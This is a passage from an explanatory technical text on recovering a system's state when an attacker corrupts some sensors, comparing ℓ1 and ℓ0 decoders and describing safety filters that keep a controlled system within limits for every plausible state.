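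The ℓ1 decoder needs a further condition. Roy and colleagues choose one component of x to recover and require the ℓ1 inequality only for vectors z whose chosen component is nonzero. For each nonzero value of that component, the gap between the two sides of the inequality must also stay above some positive number, whatever the rest of z is. The ℓ1 decoder then returns the chosen component exactly, by the same argument as for the full condition. A candidate with the wrong value for that component has a larger sum of disagreements than the true x, although candidates that differ from x only in the rest may have the same sum.

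In their example, five sensors measure x_1, x_1, x_1, x_1 − x_2 and x_1 + x_2, and the attacker controls one of them. The full ℓ1 condition fails because z = (0, 1) changes only the last two readings, by equal magnitudes. The relaxed condition holds for x_1. If the attacker controls the last sensor, |z_1 + z_2| exceeds |z_1 − z_2| by at most 2|z_1|, while the first three sensors contribute 3|z_1|, so the total change in the unattacked readings exceeds the change in the attacked one by at least |z_1|. The same bound holds if the attacker controls any other sensor.

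Suppose x = (20, 3), so the uncorrupted readings are 20, 20, 20, 17 and 23, and the attacker changes the last one to 123. The ℓ1 decoder returns 20 for the first unknown, but any value from 3 to 103 for the second gives the same total absolute error of 100. The ℓ0 decoder also returns 20 for the first unknown but allows only 3 or 103 for the second.

The condition matters because the ℓ1 decoder can fail to recover a component that the ℓ0 decoder recovers. Suppose the last two sensors report in a unit that doubles their values, so the receiver gets 20, 20, 20, 34 and 246. This doesn't change the robust subspace, and the ℓ0 decoder still returns 20 for the first unknown. But the ℓ1 decoder minimizes total disagreement, which is now 200 at (20, 3) and 150 at (70, 53), so it returns 70 for the first unknown even though three of the five sensors read 20.

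Ganesh and colleagues write that the full ℓ1 condition "cannot be relaxed", but that applies to recovering the whole vector. Roy and colleagues prove their partial result only for exact data, though they expect the same idea to work with noise. Halder and colleagues leave to future work what the ℓ1 decoder can recover for an arbitrary matrix.

### A list of possible answers

A property that isn't robust may still be partly known. In the earlier example, three sensors measure one unknown and two measure another. Only the first unknown can be recovered when one sensor is attacked, so Ux contains nothing about the second. But if the two sensors on the second unknown report 0 and 1, one of them is correct, so the unknown must be 0 or 1.

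The same applies to Gaussian matrices above the limit. With 20 readings, 10 unknowns and six attacks, no part of x is robust, but each guess about which six readings are false leaves 14 equations for the 10 unknowns, and these have at most one solution. The receiver can therefore list a finite number of candidates, one of which is the true x. If the false values are random instead of coordinated, the list almost surely contains only the true x.

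A controller can sometimes use such a list directly. Tan and colleagues studied this in 2024 for systems whose state must stay within given limits, such as a maximum speed. They call a state plausible if it fits the complete histories of at least p − q sensors. Only the true state is plausible if the system is 2q-sparse observable, but if it is only q-sparse observable, there are finitely many plausible states, because any p − q sensors determine the state.

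### Safety for every plausible state

Among the inputs that are safe for every plausible state, the controller picks the one closest to the input it would otherwise have used. An input is safe for a state if the distance to each limit shrinks by at most a fixed fraction γ in one step, so the state can approach a limit but never cross it. For example, with a speed limit of 4, a speed of 3 and γ = 0.05, the distance is 1 now and must be at least 0.95 after the next step.

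The designer doesn't know in advance which false states an attacker will make plausible, so Tan and colleagues give conditions under which the system can be kept safe against every attack on q sensors. One condition is that the histories of any p − 2q sensors determine every quantity that has a safety limit. All plausible states then agree on these quantities, so the controller can work with any plausible state. This condition is the same as the one for a robust weighted sum, with histories in place of single readings.

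Their example is a vehicle that moves in a plane. Its state consists of a position and a velocity along each of two axes, and two sensors measure each of these four numbers. If the attacker controls one sensor, only the velocities can be determined with certainty. A change in velocity along one axis affects four sensors, because it also changes the later position readings, while a shift in position affects only two. The designer can therefore guarantee that the vehicle stays within a speed limit under any attack on one sensor, but cannot guarantee a limit on its position.

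With three attacked sensors, the controller has to rely on the actual readings. In the simulation, the attacker falsified one position sensor and one velocity sensor on the first axis, and one position sensor on the second. The true initial state was (1, 1, 1, 1), and the false readings matched a vehicle that started at (2, 2, 2, 1). Three pairs of sensors disagreed, so exactly one sensor in each pair had to be false. The position and velocity on the first axis also had to be consistent over time, so they had started either both at 1 or both at 2. The position on the second axis could have started at 1 or 2 in either case, which left four plausible states that agreed only on the velocity on the second axis.

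The controller kept the position and velocity on each axis between −4 and 4 for all four, without knowing which was true. If the attacker had instead taken over both position sensors on one axis and made them agree, any position on that axis would have been plausible, and no controller could have guaranteed a limit on the position.

Finding all plausible states is slow when there are many sensors, so in 2025 Tan and colleagues developed a faster method. It splits the state into parts, one for each eigenvalue, as Mao and colleagues do. In a simulation with four parts, each part was observable from nine of the 11 sensors, and the attacker controlled five sensors. At least four of the nine were uncorrupted, but the other five could all support the same false value, so a majority vote could give the wrong answer. The method keeps every value that at least four sensors support, which leaves at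 most two values for each part.

Two values for each of four parts give up to 16 combinations. An exact method has to check which of these could result from five attacked sensors, and the number of combinations doubles with every additional part. The faster method skips this check. For each limit, it adds up the effects of the most dangerous value of each part, even if no single attack could produce that combination. In the simulation, both methods kept the system inside its safe region, which it would have left without protection. The faster method changed the inputs somewhat more than necessary. These guarantees assume noiseless readings. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) studies the problem for nonlinear systems.

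A short list of plausible states doesn't guarantee that a safe input exists. Suppose the state is a single number that doubles at each step before the controller adds its input u, and it must stay between −10 and 10. If the plausible states are 4 and 8, then u = −6 moves them to 2 and 10, which are both allowed. If they are −8 and 8, then −8 requires u ≥ 6 and 8 requires u ≤ −6, so no input is safe for both, even though the controller could keep the system safe if it knew which state was true.
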